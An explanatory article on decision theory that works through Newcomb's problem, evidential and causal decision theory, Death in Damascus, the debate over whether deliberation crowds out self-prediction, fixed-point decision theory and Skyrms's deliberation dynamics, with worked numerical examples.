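# How an agent's model of its own situation should change when others can predict its choices

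## What is a predictor, and what does an agent's model of its own situation contain?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. An agent here is a person, or anything else that picks among options for reasons. Its credence in each way the world might be is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Its utility for each outcome is a number for how much it values that outcome. To find an act's expected utility, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome and adds up the products. The usual rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility.

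The rule does not specify which probabilities go into the sum. This hardly matters in everyday problems. Whether it rains, for example, does not depend on whether a walker takes an umbrella or on what sort of person the walker is. A predictor's state, however, does depend on what the agent is like. A predictor is anything whose earlier or hidden state correlates with the agent's choice because it responds to facts about the agent. An interviewer who spoke to the agent yesterday can be a predictor, and so can a machine that scanned the agent's brain.

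*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) describes two ways a predictor might work without seeing the future. It can sort people into categories and look up what earlier members of each category chose, so knowing someone's occupation may be enough to give it some skill. Or it can simulate the person's thoughts in detail. This is beyond present technology, but Neal thinks it is the only way to reach nearly perfect accuracy.

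An agent that finds out about a predictor learns that its own choice is evidence about something else, often something it cares about. The agent's beliefs about its own situation (its options, its likely choice, its place in the world and what depends on it) make up its self-model, and philosophers disagree about which of these beliefs should change in response.

### Newcomb's problem

Most of the argument has centered on one example, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in a 1969 essay. Nozick returned to it in 1974 and 1993, as Schmidtz and Wright recount in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008).

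A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The agent knows all of this except the forecast, and wants only money.

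| | Predictor expected one box (opaque box full) | Predictor expected two boxes (opaque box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column of the table, the lower figure is $1,000 larger. Two-boxing therefore "dominates", meaning that it is better whichever forecast the predictor made. But an agent that takes one box will very probably be in the left-hand column and get $1,000,000, while an agent that takes both will very probably be in the right-hand column and get $1,000.

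Dominance reasoning is not always reliable. A student might reason that she will either pass her exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort in both cases, and that she should therefore not study. She would be wrong, because studying raises her chance of passing. When Nozick returned to Newcomb's problem in Scientific American (1974), many readers had written in with a similar objection, that the dominance argument assumes the states of the world are probabilistically independent of the acts, and that in Newcomb's problem they are not.

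Whether that complaint succeeds depends on what kind of independence dominance requires. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses this requirement to distinguish the two main theories. Requiring the states to be probabilistically independent of the acts gives evidential decision theory (EDT), while requiring only causal independence gives causal decision theory (CDT). In the student's table, the states are neither probabilistically nor causally independent of the acts. In Newcomb's table, they are causally independent but not probabilistically independent, since nothing the agent does now can alter what is in the box.

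### Evidential decision theory

EDT rates an act by how good the news would be that the agent was going to perform it. The formula is

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(S & A),

where the sum runs over the possible states S, u(S & A) is the utility of doing A in state S, and P(S | A) is the probability of S conditional on A. Conditional probability has a simple definition: P(S | A) = P(S & A) / P(A), provided P(A) is not zero. It is the share of the probability of A that falls on cases where S is also true. The denominator deserves a second look, because P(A) is the probability that the agent gives to its own act.

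Nozick attached no figure to the predictor's accuracy and asked readers only to imagine enormous confidence in it. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, use a predictor that has been right in 99% of past cases. With utility equal to dollars, this gives

V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

V(two boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000.

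So an agent that follows EDT takes one box, and the margin is enormous. Such accuracy is far more than it needs. Write R for the probability that the prediction is correct given either act. The two values become

V(one box) = R × 1,000,000

V(two boxes) = (1 − R) × 1,001,000 + R × 1,000 = 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000.

The first is larger when 2,000,000 × R is more than 1,001,000, or R is above 0.5005, so a predictor only slightly better than a fair coin is enough. In general, if the visible prize is K and the hidden prize is M, the threshold for R is ½ + K/(2M). If the hidden prize were only ten times the visible one, the threshold would rise to 55%.

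Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were 60% accurate. Neal doubts this, and at that accuracy the expected value under EDT is still higher for taking one box ($600,000) than for taking both ($401,000). Many philosophers who specify an accuracy choose 90%, which raises the expected value of taking one box to $900,000 and lowers that of taking both to $101,000.

R has to hold for one-boxers and two-boxers separately, and a good overall record does not guarantee that. Suppose 99 out of 100 people take both boxes. A predictor that forecasts two boxes for everybody will be right 99% of the time, yet every one-boxer will find the opaque box empty. The agent's choice then carries no information about the forecast, and EDT favours taking both boxes. The agent must also think that the record applies to it in particular, one of several conditions Neal sets for a realistic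 Newcomb problem.

### Causal decision theory

CDT rates an act by the good it can be expected to bring about. In the version that the philosopher David Lewis published in 1981, the states are "dependency hypotheses". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, each of these is a complete account, down to the last relevant detail, of which things that matter to the agent its present acts would influence, and how. The formula is

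U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(K & A),

where the sum runs over the dependency hypotheses K. The probabilities are unconditional: the agent does not revise P(K) on the supposition that it performs A. It has no need to look for causal influence in the probabilities, because each K already states what would follow from each act.

Since the agent in Newcomb's problem cares only about money, two such hypotheses are enough. On one of them the box is full, so that one-boxing would bring $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000. On the other the box is empty, and the acts would bring nothing and $1,000. Let q be the agent's credence that the box is full. Then

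U(one box) = 1,000,000 × q

U(two boxes) = 1,001,000 × q + 1,000 × (1 − q) = 1,000,000 × q + 1,000.

Two-boxing comes out exactly $1,000 ahead for every value of q, and the comparison does not depend on R. An agent that follows CDT can agree that one-boxing would be good news about what the box contains, but it does not treat that news as a reason to one-box.

Gibbard and Harper (1978) drew much the same distinction between V and U in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. They used probabilities of conditionals, such as "if I were to take one box, the box would be full", where Lewis used dependency hypotheses. The two versions agree in ordinary cases, including Newcomb's problem.

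A third way of stating CDT uses causal graphs, and much of the recent work depends on it. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow for each direct influence. In the graph of Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the agent's disposition to its decision and to the prediction, and from both the decision and the prediction to the payoff. No arrow connects the decision and the prediction. Each node has an equation that gives its value in terms of the nodes with arrows into it and any background factors the graph leaves out.

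Conditioning on a decision means looking only at the cases in which it occurs. The equations stay the same, so one-boxing is evidence of a one-boxing disposition, which is evidence of a full box. An intervention, as Sjölander (2026) explains in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, deletes the equation for one variable and substitutes a fixed value for that variable in the other equations. This can change what is causally downstream of the variable, but not what is upstream. Intervening on the decision removes the arrow from disposition to decision, so the decision is no longer evidence about the prediction.

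In this notation, where U is now the utility itself, EDT maximises E(U | A = a), the expected utility among cases where the act is a. CDT maximises E(U(a)), the expected utility if something outside the model were to set the act to a. The second quantity can also be written with Pearl's "do" operator as E(U | do(A = a)).

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* presents an argument for taking both boxes in which the agent imagines a friend who helped prepare the boxes and can signal which choice would pay more. The friend will signal "take both" whether the opaque box is full or empty. The agent already knows what the advice would be, so it might as well follow it, even if no such friend exists. One-boxers answer that people who choose as they do nearly always leave with a million. The textbook reports no consensus after more than fifty years.

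### Three more cases

The smoking lesion problem has a correlation like the one in Newcomb's problem, but no predictor. Suppose that smoking does not cause cancer, and that a genetic lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. The agent enjoys smoking a little and fears cancer a great deal. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* assigns utility 1 to smoking without cancer, 0 to neither, −9 to both and −10 to cancer without smoking. Suppose also that the probability of cancer is 0.8 if the agent smokes and 0.2 if it does not. Under EDT, smoking has an expected utility of 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and abstaining has 0.2 × (−10) = −2, so the agent abstains. Under CDT, the agent smokes, because smoking is better by 1 whether or not it gets cancer. Many people drawn to one-boxing find abstaining odd here, since it can only hide a sign of the lesion, not remove it. The lesion helps to produce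 facts about the agent rather than responding to them as a predictor does.

The twin prisoner's dilemma replaces the predictor with another chooser. Two prisoners in separate cells must each confess or stay silent. In the same textbook's version, both get five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves eight years. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does. In the twin case, the prisoners also know that they think alike. If the agent is 80% confident that its twin will choose as it does, EDT gives confession an expected sentence of 4 years and silence one of 2.4 years, so it favours silence. CDT favours confession, because neither prisoner can affect the other's choice. MacDermott and colleagues make the likeness exact by giving both players identical source code. Each twin's choice is as informative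 about the other's as a forecast would be, even though neither has tried to forecast anything. Gibbard and Harper saw that each player therefore faces a Newcomb problem.

Death in Damascus, which also comes from Gibbard and Harper, has a different structure. A man in Damascus learns that Death has an appointment with him tomorrow. He can stay or ride to Aleppo. Death, who is rarely wrong, has already predicted where the man will be and chosen a city based on that prediction. The man lives only if he and Death are in different cities.

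With 99% accuracy, and utility 1 for living and 0 for dying, EDT gives both cities the same value, 0.01. The Alignment Forum's page *Death in Damascus* adds that such an agent will go wherever its last days would be more comfortable. CDT has no fixed answer. Suppose the man becomes 90% sure that he will ride to Aleppo. His credence that Death is waiting there should then be 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892, so staying in Damascus has expected utility 0.892 and leaving has 0.108. He therefore decides to stay, but once he is equally sure of staying, leaving looks better by the same margin. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) classes this as decision instability. Neither act is dominant, so the man's expectation of his own behaviour affects which one CDT recommends, unlike in the problem with the boxes.

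### The parts of a self-model

Both formulas need a model of the situation before they can give an answer. Sjölander complains that decision theorists often leave this model implicit, and gives it its own variable, M, distinct from the reality it describes. Two agents can follow the same theory in front of the same boxes and still choose differently because their models differ. A predictor can give an agent reason to change five parts of its self-model: the possibilities it contains, its account of what causes what, the agent's expectation of its own act, the agent's location, and the point of view from which the agent evaluates its options. The main proposals differ over which of these the agent should change.

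The possibilities come first because an agent cannot give a probability to a state it has never conceived of. If an agent sees the two boxes but has never thought that anybody might have forecast its choice, it considers only whether the opaque box is full or empty. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, notes that without a predictor, EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes. They conflict only when the agent adds the possibility of a forecast and links it to its own choice. The possibilities also include the agent's options. An agent might think of tossing a coin, and Nozick had to stipulate that the predictor would leave the opaque box empty in that event.

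The agent's model also contains a causal structure. The graph above includes the agent's disposition, its decision and the prediction, and CDT intervenes on the decision. One could draw the graph differently or intervene somewhere else. If the agent treats itself as setting its policy, the rule that produces its decision, then the prediction is downstream of what it sets, and causal reasoning favors one-boxing. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn reaches one-boxing with a causal model that separates the decision from its execution. The twin case also raises the question of whether intervening on a policy changes one copy of the code as it runs on one machine or changes what the code does wherever it runs.

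The agent's expectation of its own act, or its act credence, is easy to overlook. Huttegger calls it "choice probability" and defines it as the agent's credence that it will choose a certain act at the end of deliberation. In EDT, it appears in the denominator of every conditional probability. CDT leaves it out of the formula, but it can still affect the result through the agent's credences about the world. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% predictor, an agent that is 90% sure it will take one box should be 89.2% sure that the box is full, so CDT values taking one box at $892,000 and taking both at $893,000. If the agent is only 10% sure, the values drop to $108,000 and $109,000. It then expects much less money but still takes both boxes. In Damascus, the same shift in act credence reverses the choice. Isaac Levi denied that an agent can have such credences while it deliberates, and James Joyce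 has defended them.

Location means the agent's view of who it is, and of where and when it is choosing. A complete description of the world could leave this open, just as a perfect map doesn't show a lost hiker where she is on it. Philosophers represent such beliefs with centred worlds, which are possible worlds with an individual, place and time marked in them. The centre is obvious for most decisions, but not if the predictor simulates the agent's thoughts and the simulation is itself conscious. The agent may then be unable to tell whether it is the person in front of the boxes or the simulation whose choice will determine what goes into them.

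The point of view from which an agent evaluates its options is more a decision about which beliefs to use than a belief itself. MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor put a million dollars in the second box only if it expected that the agent would take only that box if it saw the money there. An agent that sees the million and reasons from what it now knows will take both boxes. EDT and CDT agree here because the agent can already see the contents, so its choice gives it no further evidence about them. But if the agent had ranked its possible policies before looking, it would have ranked leaving the $1,000 behind highest, because a reliable predictor fills the box for agents with that policy. An updateless agent keeps using those earlier probabilities even after it sees the money.

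## Can an agent believe a prediction of its choice while it is still choosing?

In the Damascus case, CDT's advice depended on how likely the man thought he was to ride to Aleppo. Some philosophers deny that he should assign this probability at all while he is deciding. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a model of a decision should contain no probabilities for the acts the agent is choosing among. Isaac Levi gave this view its slogan, "deliberation crowds out prediction". Both allow other people to assign a probability to the agent's choice, and allow the agent to do so before or after deliberating.

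If they are right, the agent must give up other credences too. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and believing that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he has no credence that he will go to Iraq, he can have none that she will worry. An agent facing a reliable predictor has the same problem. If it accepts that the predictor is 99% accurate and is 89.2% sure that the opaque box is full, it is committed to being 90% sure that it will take one box. So if it can have no credence about its choice, it can have none about the box. CDT would still recommend two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, because it does so whatever the agent's credence about the box, but in Damascus it would have no expected utilities to compare.

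### The betting argument

A common way to measure an agent's credence is to find a bet it considers fair. If the agent thinks 70 cents is a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if it rains, its credence in rain is 0.7. This method fails when the bet is on the agent's own present choice, because the agent can decide whether the bet pays.

Suppose an agent values a glass of red wine at 10 units of utility and a glass of white at 8, and someone offers it bets in the same units. A bet that pays 1 if it chooses red is worth taking at any price below 1, since the agent can win it by choosing the wine it already prefers. A bet on white is worth taking only if the net gain is more than the 2 units the agent loses by giving up the red. The agent will therefore refuse to pay 1.5 for a bet that returns 3 but will pay 5 for one that returns 10, although the odds are the same. It will even pay 97 for a bet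 that returns 100, because the net gain of 3 is more than the 2 units it gives up. If betting prices measured credence, that would suggest the agent was at least 97% sure of choosing white. Spohn argued that an agent's willingness to bet on its own act depends on the gain and not on the odds.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, extends this argument. The agent would pay anything up to the full prize for a bet on red, the option it prefers, so its fair betting rate for red is 1. If this rate is also its credence, it is certain that it will choose red. But Levi holds that each option must remain a serious possibility while the agent is deliberating, meaning that nothing it fully believes rules the option out. If the agent is certain that it will choose red, white is no longer an option. The same reasoning would remove all but the best options from every decision, leaving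 no inferior options for a theory of rational choice to exclude.

Levi's solution is to drop the act credences. He considers them useless in deliberation because an agent could not use them to calculate expected utilities. He does not call them incoherent, and an agent could still have them.

Levi also concludes that Newcomb's problem, as usually described, is not a proper decision problem. He takes the predictor's reliability to be the probability of a choice given the forecast, but EDT needs the probability of a forecast given the choice. To derive the second from the first, the agent needs a credence about the forecast. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that the predictor expected one-boxing, and that people do what the predictor expected 99% of the time. Its credence that it will take one box must then be 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.108, which is the kind of credence Levi rules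 out.

The agent can avoid this problem by starting with the probability of a correct forecast given each act, without deriving it from anything else. Levi accepts theories that use conditional probabilities in this way. Hájek, who rejects Levi's thesis, also prefers to treat conditional probabilities as basic. The agent can then apply EDT without P(A), so Levi's thesis threatens EDT less than the formula in the previous section might suggest.

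### Joyce's and Hájek's replies

The betting argument depends on credences being the same thing as betting rates. Hájek is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, because he does so every night. If somebody promised him a million dollars for falling asleep, he would be much less confident, since he would probably lie awake thinking about the money. The bet changes the credence it is supposed to measure, but he had a credence before anyone offered the bet. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, had already argued that credences and betting rates can differ in such cases.

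Hájek also objects to the rest of Levi's argument. A rational agent can doubt that it will choose rationally. Even if it is sure that it will pick the best option, it may not yet know which option is best, and finding out may be the purpose of deliberating. Being certain that one won't drink the white wine is also different from being unable to drink it.

He also finds it strange that credences should vanish when deliberation begins and return when it ends, since the agent has learned nothing that would justify either change. Suppose you read about an unnamed person's options, tastes and habits, form a view of what this person will choose, and then discover that the person is you. The discovery seems to give you no reason to drop that view, and you would appear to have more evidence than an onlooker, since you can also notice which way you are leaning.

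Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory*, agrees with Levi that "I will probably do this, so I should" is bad reasoning. He holds that an agent's credences about its own acts do not help justify its choice but are needed to explain how it comes to make that choice. An agent that thinks it is free believes that deciding on an act will cause it to perform the act. Its beliefs about its own decisions are also self-fulfilling under the right conditions, so if it becomes convinced that it has decided on an act, it has. It can therefore change its mind without first finding new evidence about itself, because the change provides that evidence. Joyce takes this idea from the philosopher David Velleman, who calls it "epistemic freedom".

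Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, uses the same idea to defend CDT. He argues that a deliberating agent can create evidence about its act that outweighs any earlier correlation between acts and states, and that Newcomb problems are therefore genuine counterexamples to EDT. The argument is convincing about the agent's credence about its own act. It is less clear why it should affect the probability that the predictor is right about people who decide as the agent does, which is what EDT relies on.

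### A narrower thesis

In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) defend a more limited version of the thesis that Hájek calls "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences" (DARC). They see vanishing credences as ordinary. The detective Miss Marple might be 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it, then find new evidence over lunch. While she is still thinking it through, it would be misleading to report that she is 75% confident, but she has no new figure yet. Any real agent will have gaps like this, because updating takes time.

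If this were the only reason, a faster thinker would have no gap. Liu and Price think there is a deeper reason, which philosophers call transparency. When someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you consider whether it is raining rather than examining your own mind. Likewise, when someone asks what you are going to do, and the decision is yours to make now, you consider what to do.

Liu and Price give the example of a guest at a bed and breakfast. The owner asks whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to have it tomorrow. He answers the first question by making a decision and the second by making a forecast. But if she asks whether he will have toast today and whether he *expects* to have toast today, she has asked the same thing twice. An assistant on the guest's phone might forecast his order while he thinks, but it isn't responsible for the decision. Liu and Price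 accept that the thesis fails if the guest and the phone count as a single agent.

In a companion paper, *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019), Liu and Price argue that Joyce and Levi largely agree. Joyce accepts the "evidential autonomy thesis", his term for the claim that a deliberating agent may legitimately ignore evidence about what it is likely to do. When he says that the agent has beliefs about its choice, he means beliefs that it forms by deciding. Levi would call these intentions, and he never denied that a deliberating agent can form them. Liu and Price would strengthen Joyce's thesis. They hold that a deliberating agent has already set the evidence aside, so ignoring it is not optional.

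This account explains beliefs that come from deciding well, but agents also form beliefs about themselves from their track records. Vavova's *Deliberation and prediction* uses Berislav Marušić's example of two aspiring marathon runners. One has kept about 30% of her past exercise resolutions. The other always keeps hers, but can run only if she wins a place in a lottery, and her chance of winning is 30%. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. Vavova thinks the first runner would be wrong to view her own chances as the bookmaker does, because it is up to her whether she sticks to her training. She should still consider her record, since it shows that the training will be hard and that she may need support. Vavova concludes that deliberation complicates prediction but does not rule it out.

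### Being certain before deciding

In the draft paper *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) rejects the idea that predicting and deciding require different points of view. On her account, an agent uses evidence to settle whether it *will* do something, and reasons for and against the act to settle *whether to* do it. Settling one does not settle the other, so an agent can be certain that it will do something and still have to decide to do it.

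An obvious objection is that the certainty comes from the decision. If you predict your choice by considering the reasons that will persuade you, you may already have been persuaded. Hieronymi therefore turns to predictions based on testimony. Suppose you are wondering whether to adopt a child. Your best friend or your therapist is confident that you will, and you trust this person enough to be confident too. You have not decided, because you do not yet see the reasons as your friend expects you to. As you gradually come to see them that way, you need not put the prediction out of your mind, and if anything you will be more impressed by how well your friend knows you.

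She also has a more fanciful example, in which she pays neuroscientists to make sure that she decides to go for a walk at 7:30 every morning. One cold morning she decides to stay on the couch, but she remains confident that they will somehow change her mind. At 7:30 she thinks she might as well go, and she goes. Her confidence never wavered, but it did not get her off the couch, and she still had to decide to go.

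Hieronymi explains these cases by separating certainty from imperviousness. An outcome is impervious if nothing the agent decides will affect it. For example, a person may have a genetic condition with a 30% chance of becoming terminal whatever she does. The outcome is uncertain, but there is no point in trying to decide it. You are certain of the adoption, but it will happen only if you decide on it. The same distinction applies when a nearly perfect predictor has forecast an agent's choice. The forecast is accurate because of how the agent will deliberate, so the agent cannot skip deliberating on the grounds that the result is already known.

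These cases are a major problem for Levi's claim that every option must remain a serious possibility during deliberation. Liu and Price could reply that you set your friend's testimony aside whenever you are weighing the reasons. But the example doesn't seem to require this, and Hieronymi's description is more natural.

A further question is whether a prediction of one's own behavior can be a reason for acting. White (2020), in *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning*, imagines a friend who has come into money and says he will probably gamble it away. The friend agrees that saving it would be better, but insists that he is only making a prediction. White argues that such predictions can justify a choice only within limits. Hieronymi discusses another of White's characters, Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets. Pierre betrays a friend's secret now because he expects to let it slip eventually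 and may as well enjoy the benefits. White objects that Pierre is profiting from his own weakness. In a variation, Pierre reveals the secret now because he would otherwise reveal it later, when it would do far more damage. White and Hieronymi both find this acceptable, although the prediction is much the same.

Pierre is predicting a later act, but *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) gives a case about a present act. Bob enjoys doing the opposite of what he or others predict. It seems reasonable for him to take predictions into account, because they affect how much he will enjoy each option. But he may then be unable to both predict his own act correctly and do what he prefers.

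### When the agent hears the prediction

The predictor in Newcomb's problem keeps its forecast secret. If it announced the forecast, the announcement might change the agent's choice, and the predictor would have to account for that. Let x be the announced probability that the agent will perform some act, and f(x) the probability that the agent performs it after hearing the announcement. The announcement is accurate if f(x) = x, which means that x is a fixed point of f.

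Suppose f(x) = 0.2 + 0.6x, so the announcement only partly sways the agent. If the predictor announces 80%, the chance will be 68%. If it corrects itself and announces 68%, the chance will fall to 60.8%. To find an accurate announcement, it has to solve x = 0.2 + 0.6x. This gives 0.4x = 0.2, so the only accurate announcement is 50%.

Now suppose f(x) = 3x² − 2x³. An agent would behave like this if it asked three friends for advice and followed the majority, and each friend independently recommended the act with probability x. Setting f(x) equal to x and rearranging gives x(2x − 1)(x − 1) = 0, so predictions of 0, 0.5 and 1 are all accurate.

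| Announced probability | Chance if f(x) = 0.2 + 0.6x | Chance if f(x) = 3x² − 2x³ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1 |

In the last column, a predictor that knows everything about the agent still cannot determine from that knowledge alone which prediction to announce, because it could truthfully say either that the agent is certain to perform the act or that the agent is certain not to.

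An agent determined to do the opposite of what the predictor announces causes the reverse problem, because no yes-or-no announcement is accurate. Announcing a probability does not help if the agent performs the act whenever the announced figure is below 50% and refrains otherwise, since the actual chance is then always 0% or 100% and never matches the announcement. But some probability is accurate if the agent's chance of acting varies continuously with the announcement. The chance cannot be below an announcement of 0% or above an announcement of 100%, so the two must be equal at some announcement from 0% to 100%. For example, if the chance fell steadily from 100% to 0% as the announcement rose from 49% to 51%, an announcement of 50% would be accurate.

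A contrary agent can still be predictable. A predictor could know exactly how the agent will respond to what it is told, and write the correct prediction in a sealed envelope, but it can't tell the agent that prediction without making it false. Similarly, if the man in Damascus wants to live and learns which city Death has chosen, he will go to the other one.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent that hears the forecast before choosing also learns what is in the opaque box. If the agent follows EDT or CDT and fully trusts the announcement, it will take both boxes whatever it hears, so "both boxes" is the only accurate forecast. Another agent might take one box if it hears "one box" and both if it hears "both boxes". Either forecast would then be accurate, and the predictor's choice between them would determine whether the agent leaves with $1,000,000 or $1,000.

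### Choosing among accurate beliefs

An agent's own expectations can influence its behavior just as an announcement can. Sometimes several different expectations would each come true if the agent adopted them. Abram Demski, drawing on ideas from Scott Garrabrant and others, has proposed fixed-point decision theory (FixDT), in which the agent should adopt whichever of these expectations is best for it.

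An agent normally starts with a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to each way the world might be. In FixDT, it starts with a function b that takes any distribution p it might adopt and gives the distribution that would be correct if it did. If the agent thinks its beliefs have no influence on the world, b gives the same answer every time. FixDT then imposes two constraints:

- The agent's beliefs must not refute themselves, so it may only adopt a p for which b(p) = p.
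- Among the distributions that pass this test, it must adopt the one with the highest expected utility.

Suppose that, for the agent with the three friends, its own expectation replaces the announcement. If acting is worth 10 to the agent and not acting is worth 0, the three fixed points have expected utilities of 0, 5 and 10, so it should become certain that it will act. With f(x) = 0.2 + 0.6x, the only fixed point is 0.5, so the agent must expect to act with that probability.

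Demski suggests that all decisions might work like this. A robot's motor could be wired to switch on whenever the robot is more than 75% confident that the motor will switch on. The robot would then control the motor by choosing what to believe about it, with no separate step for choosing an act. This is close to Joyce's account of decisions as self-fulfilling beliefs, but it raises the problem of how the robot could discover fixed points that it does not already believe in.

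A forum post, *On decision-prediction fixed points*, makes a similar suggestion and adds that weakness of will is a failure to predict oneself. One commenter objected that people can know exactly what they will do and still wish they would do something else. FixDT offers little help to such people, because if they won't do what they wish they would do no matter what they believe, doing it is not a fixed point.

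FixDT resembles the philosopher Hilary Greaves's work on epistemic decision theory, which evaluates credences much as decision theory evaluates acts, but by accuracy instead of ordinary utility. In one of her cases, Bob is about to jump over a chasm, and his chance of success equals his confidence that he will succeed, so every level of confidence is a fixed point. One version of Greaves's theory permits all of them, while under FixDT, Bob should be certain of success if he wants to reach the other side.

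In another of her cases, Emily can see a child playing. Ten more children are indoors, and each will come out with a chance of 1 − c/2, where c is Emily's credence that the first child is there. If she believes her eyes, each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out. If inaccuracy is measured by the squared difference between credence and truth, her expected total is then 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she instead becomes certain that the first child is not there, her error about that child adds 1 to her total, but she can be certain and correct about the other ten, so the total falls to 1. Most people think it would be irrational for her to adopt this false belief, even though it makes her beliefs more accurate overall. FixDT rules it out because, according to b, the child is there whatever Emily believes.

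The second constraint is harder to defend. Many philosophers hold that beliefs should follow the evidence rather than the benefits of having them. Before Bob settles on a level of confidence, he may have no more evidence that he will succeed than that he will fail, yet FixDT tells him to expect success because he would prefer it. Joyce answered a similar worry about decisions by arguing that a self-fulfilling belief creates its own evidence. But adopting a belief that will turn out to be true is different from believing something because the evidence shows it is true. Liu and Price imagine a coin with a sentence on each face stating that the coin will land with that face up. Whichever sentence lands face up will be true, but there could still have been evidence beforehand about how the coin would land. Similarly, if Bob has usually lost his nerve at the edge, he already has evidence about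 whether he will succeed.

The objection is much weaker when the belief is about the agent's own present act. Choosing a fixed point is then hard to distinguish from making a decision, and nobody expects people to base their decisions on evidence about what they will decide. But under FixDT, Bob would choose his belief about landing safely for its benefits, even though he can decide only whether to jump, not whether he lands safely.

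## How should an agent revise its beliefs as it notices which way it is leaning?

Under FixDT, an agent adopts the best of the expectations that would come true. In an older model, the agent reaches a fixed point gradually. It notices which option currently looks better, treats this as evidence about what it will do, works out what that implies about the predictor, and then reevaluates its options. The philosopher Brian Skyrms developed this model in the 1980s and gave a full account of it in his 1990 book *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*. Like Joyce, and unlike Levi, he assumes that a deliberating agent can have credences about its own acts. Most of the debate about the model concerns agents that follow CDT.

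An agent might wonder why it shouldn't immediately take the act with the highest expected utility. Pacuit, in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, gives Skyrms's answer that stopping deliberation is incoherent if the agent thinks there is any chance that what it learns by continuing will change its decision.

### The updating rule

At each stage the agent has a credence for each act and an expected utility U for each act, which it calculates from its current beliefs about the predictor. The average of these utilities, weighted by the act credences, is the value of the "status quo", or SQ. An act's "covetability" is the amount by which it beats the status quo, or zero if it doesn't:

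Cov(A) = max(U(A) − SQ, 0).

The agent then changes its credence in each act from P(A) to

P′(A) = (k × P(A) + Cov(A)) / (k + Σ Cov(B)),

where the sum runs over all the acts B. This rule is the Nash map, and *Deliberation Dynamics*, an online simulator of Skyrms's model, uses it. The constant k sets the pace, with larger values making the agent slower to change its mind. After each step the agent adjusts its beliefs about the predictor to fit its new act credences. This changes the expected utilities, and the cycle starts again.

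The Nash map is one of many rules that "seek the good". Such a rule raises the agent's credence in an act only if the act is better than the status quo, and it raises the agent's total credence in all acts better than the status quo. Pacuit notes that all such rules have the same fixed points, so they differ only in how the agent reaches a fixed point and, if there are several, which one it reaches.

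Death in Damascus shows the rule at work. Suppose that Death is right 90% of the time whichever city the man chooses, that surviving is worth 100, and that the ride to Aleppo costs 10. Let p be the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo. His credence that Death is in Aleppo should be 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p. Then

U(Damascus) = 100 × (0.1 + 0.8p) = 10 + 80p

U(Aleppo) = 100 × (0.9 − 0.8p) − 10 = 80 − 80p.

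The two are equal when 160p = 70, or p = 0.4375, and both acts are then worth 45.

If the man starts at p = 0.5, Aleppo is worth 40, Damascus is worth 50 and the status quo is worth 45. Only Damascus is covetable, because it is worth 5 more than the status quo. With k = 100, his new credence in going to Aleppo is 50/105, or about 0.476, and the next few steps are smaller.

| Step | Credence in going to Aleppo | U(Aleppo) | U(Damascus) |
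|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 40.0 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 0.476 | 41.9 | 48.1 |
| 2 | 0.463 | 43.0 | 47.0 |
| 3 | 0.454 | 43.7 | 46.3 |
| Limit | 0.4375 | 45.0 | 45.0 |

With k = 10 the man overreacts. His credence goes from 0.5 to 0.333, then to 0.684, 0.185 and 0.810, and never settles. Armendt (2019) explains in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* that continuous deliberation will reach equilibrium in this problem, while deliberation in separate steps may oscillate unless the adjustments shrink over time.

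At equilibrium the man is 45% confident that Death is in Aleppo and 55% confident that Death is in Damascus. Aleppo's better odds exactly offset the cost of the ride. The cost has raised his credence that he will stay to 56.25%, but staying is no better than going.

### Acts that still look best once chosen

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed that an agent should choose a "ratifiable" act, one that still looks best supposing the agent has decided on it. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, formalizes this by defining an act A as ratifiable if U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A) for every alternative B. Here U(B | A) is the expected utility B would have if the agent updated its beliefs about the world on the news that it will do A.

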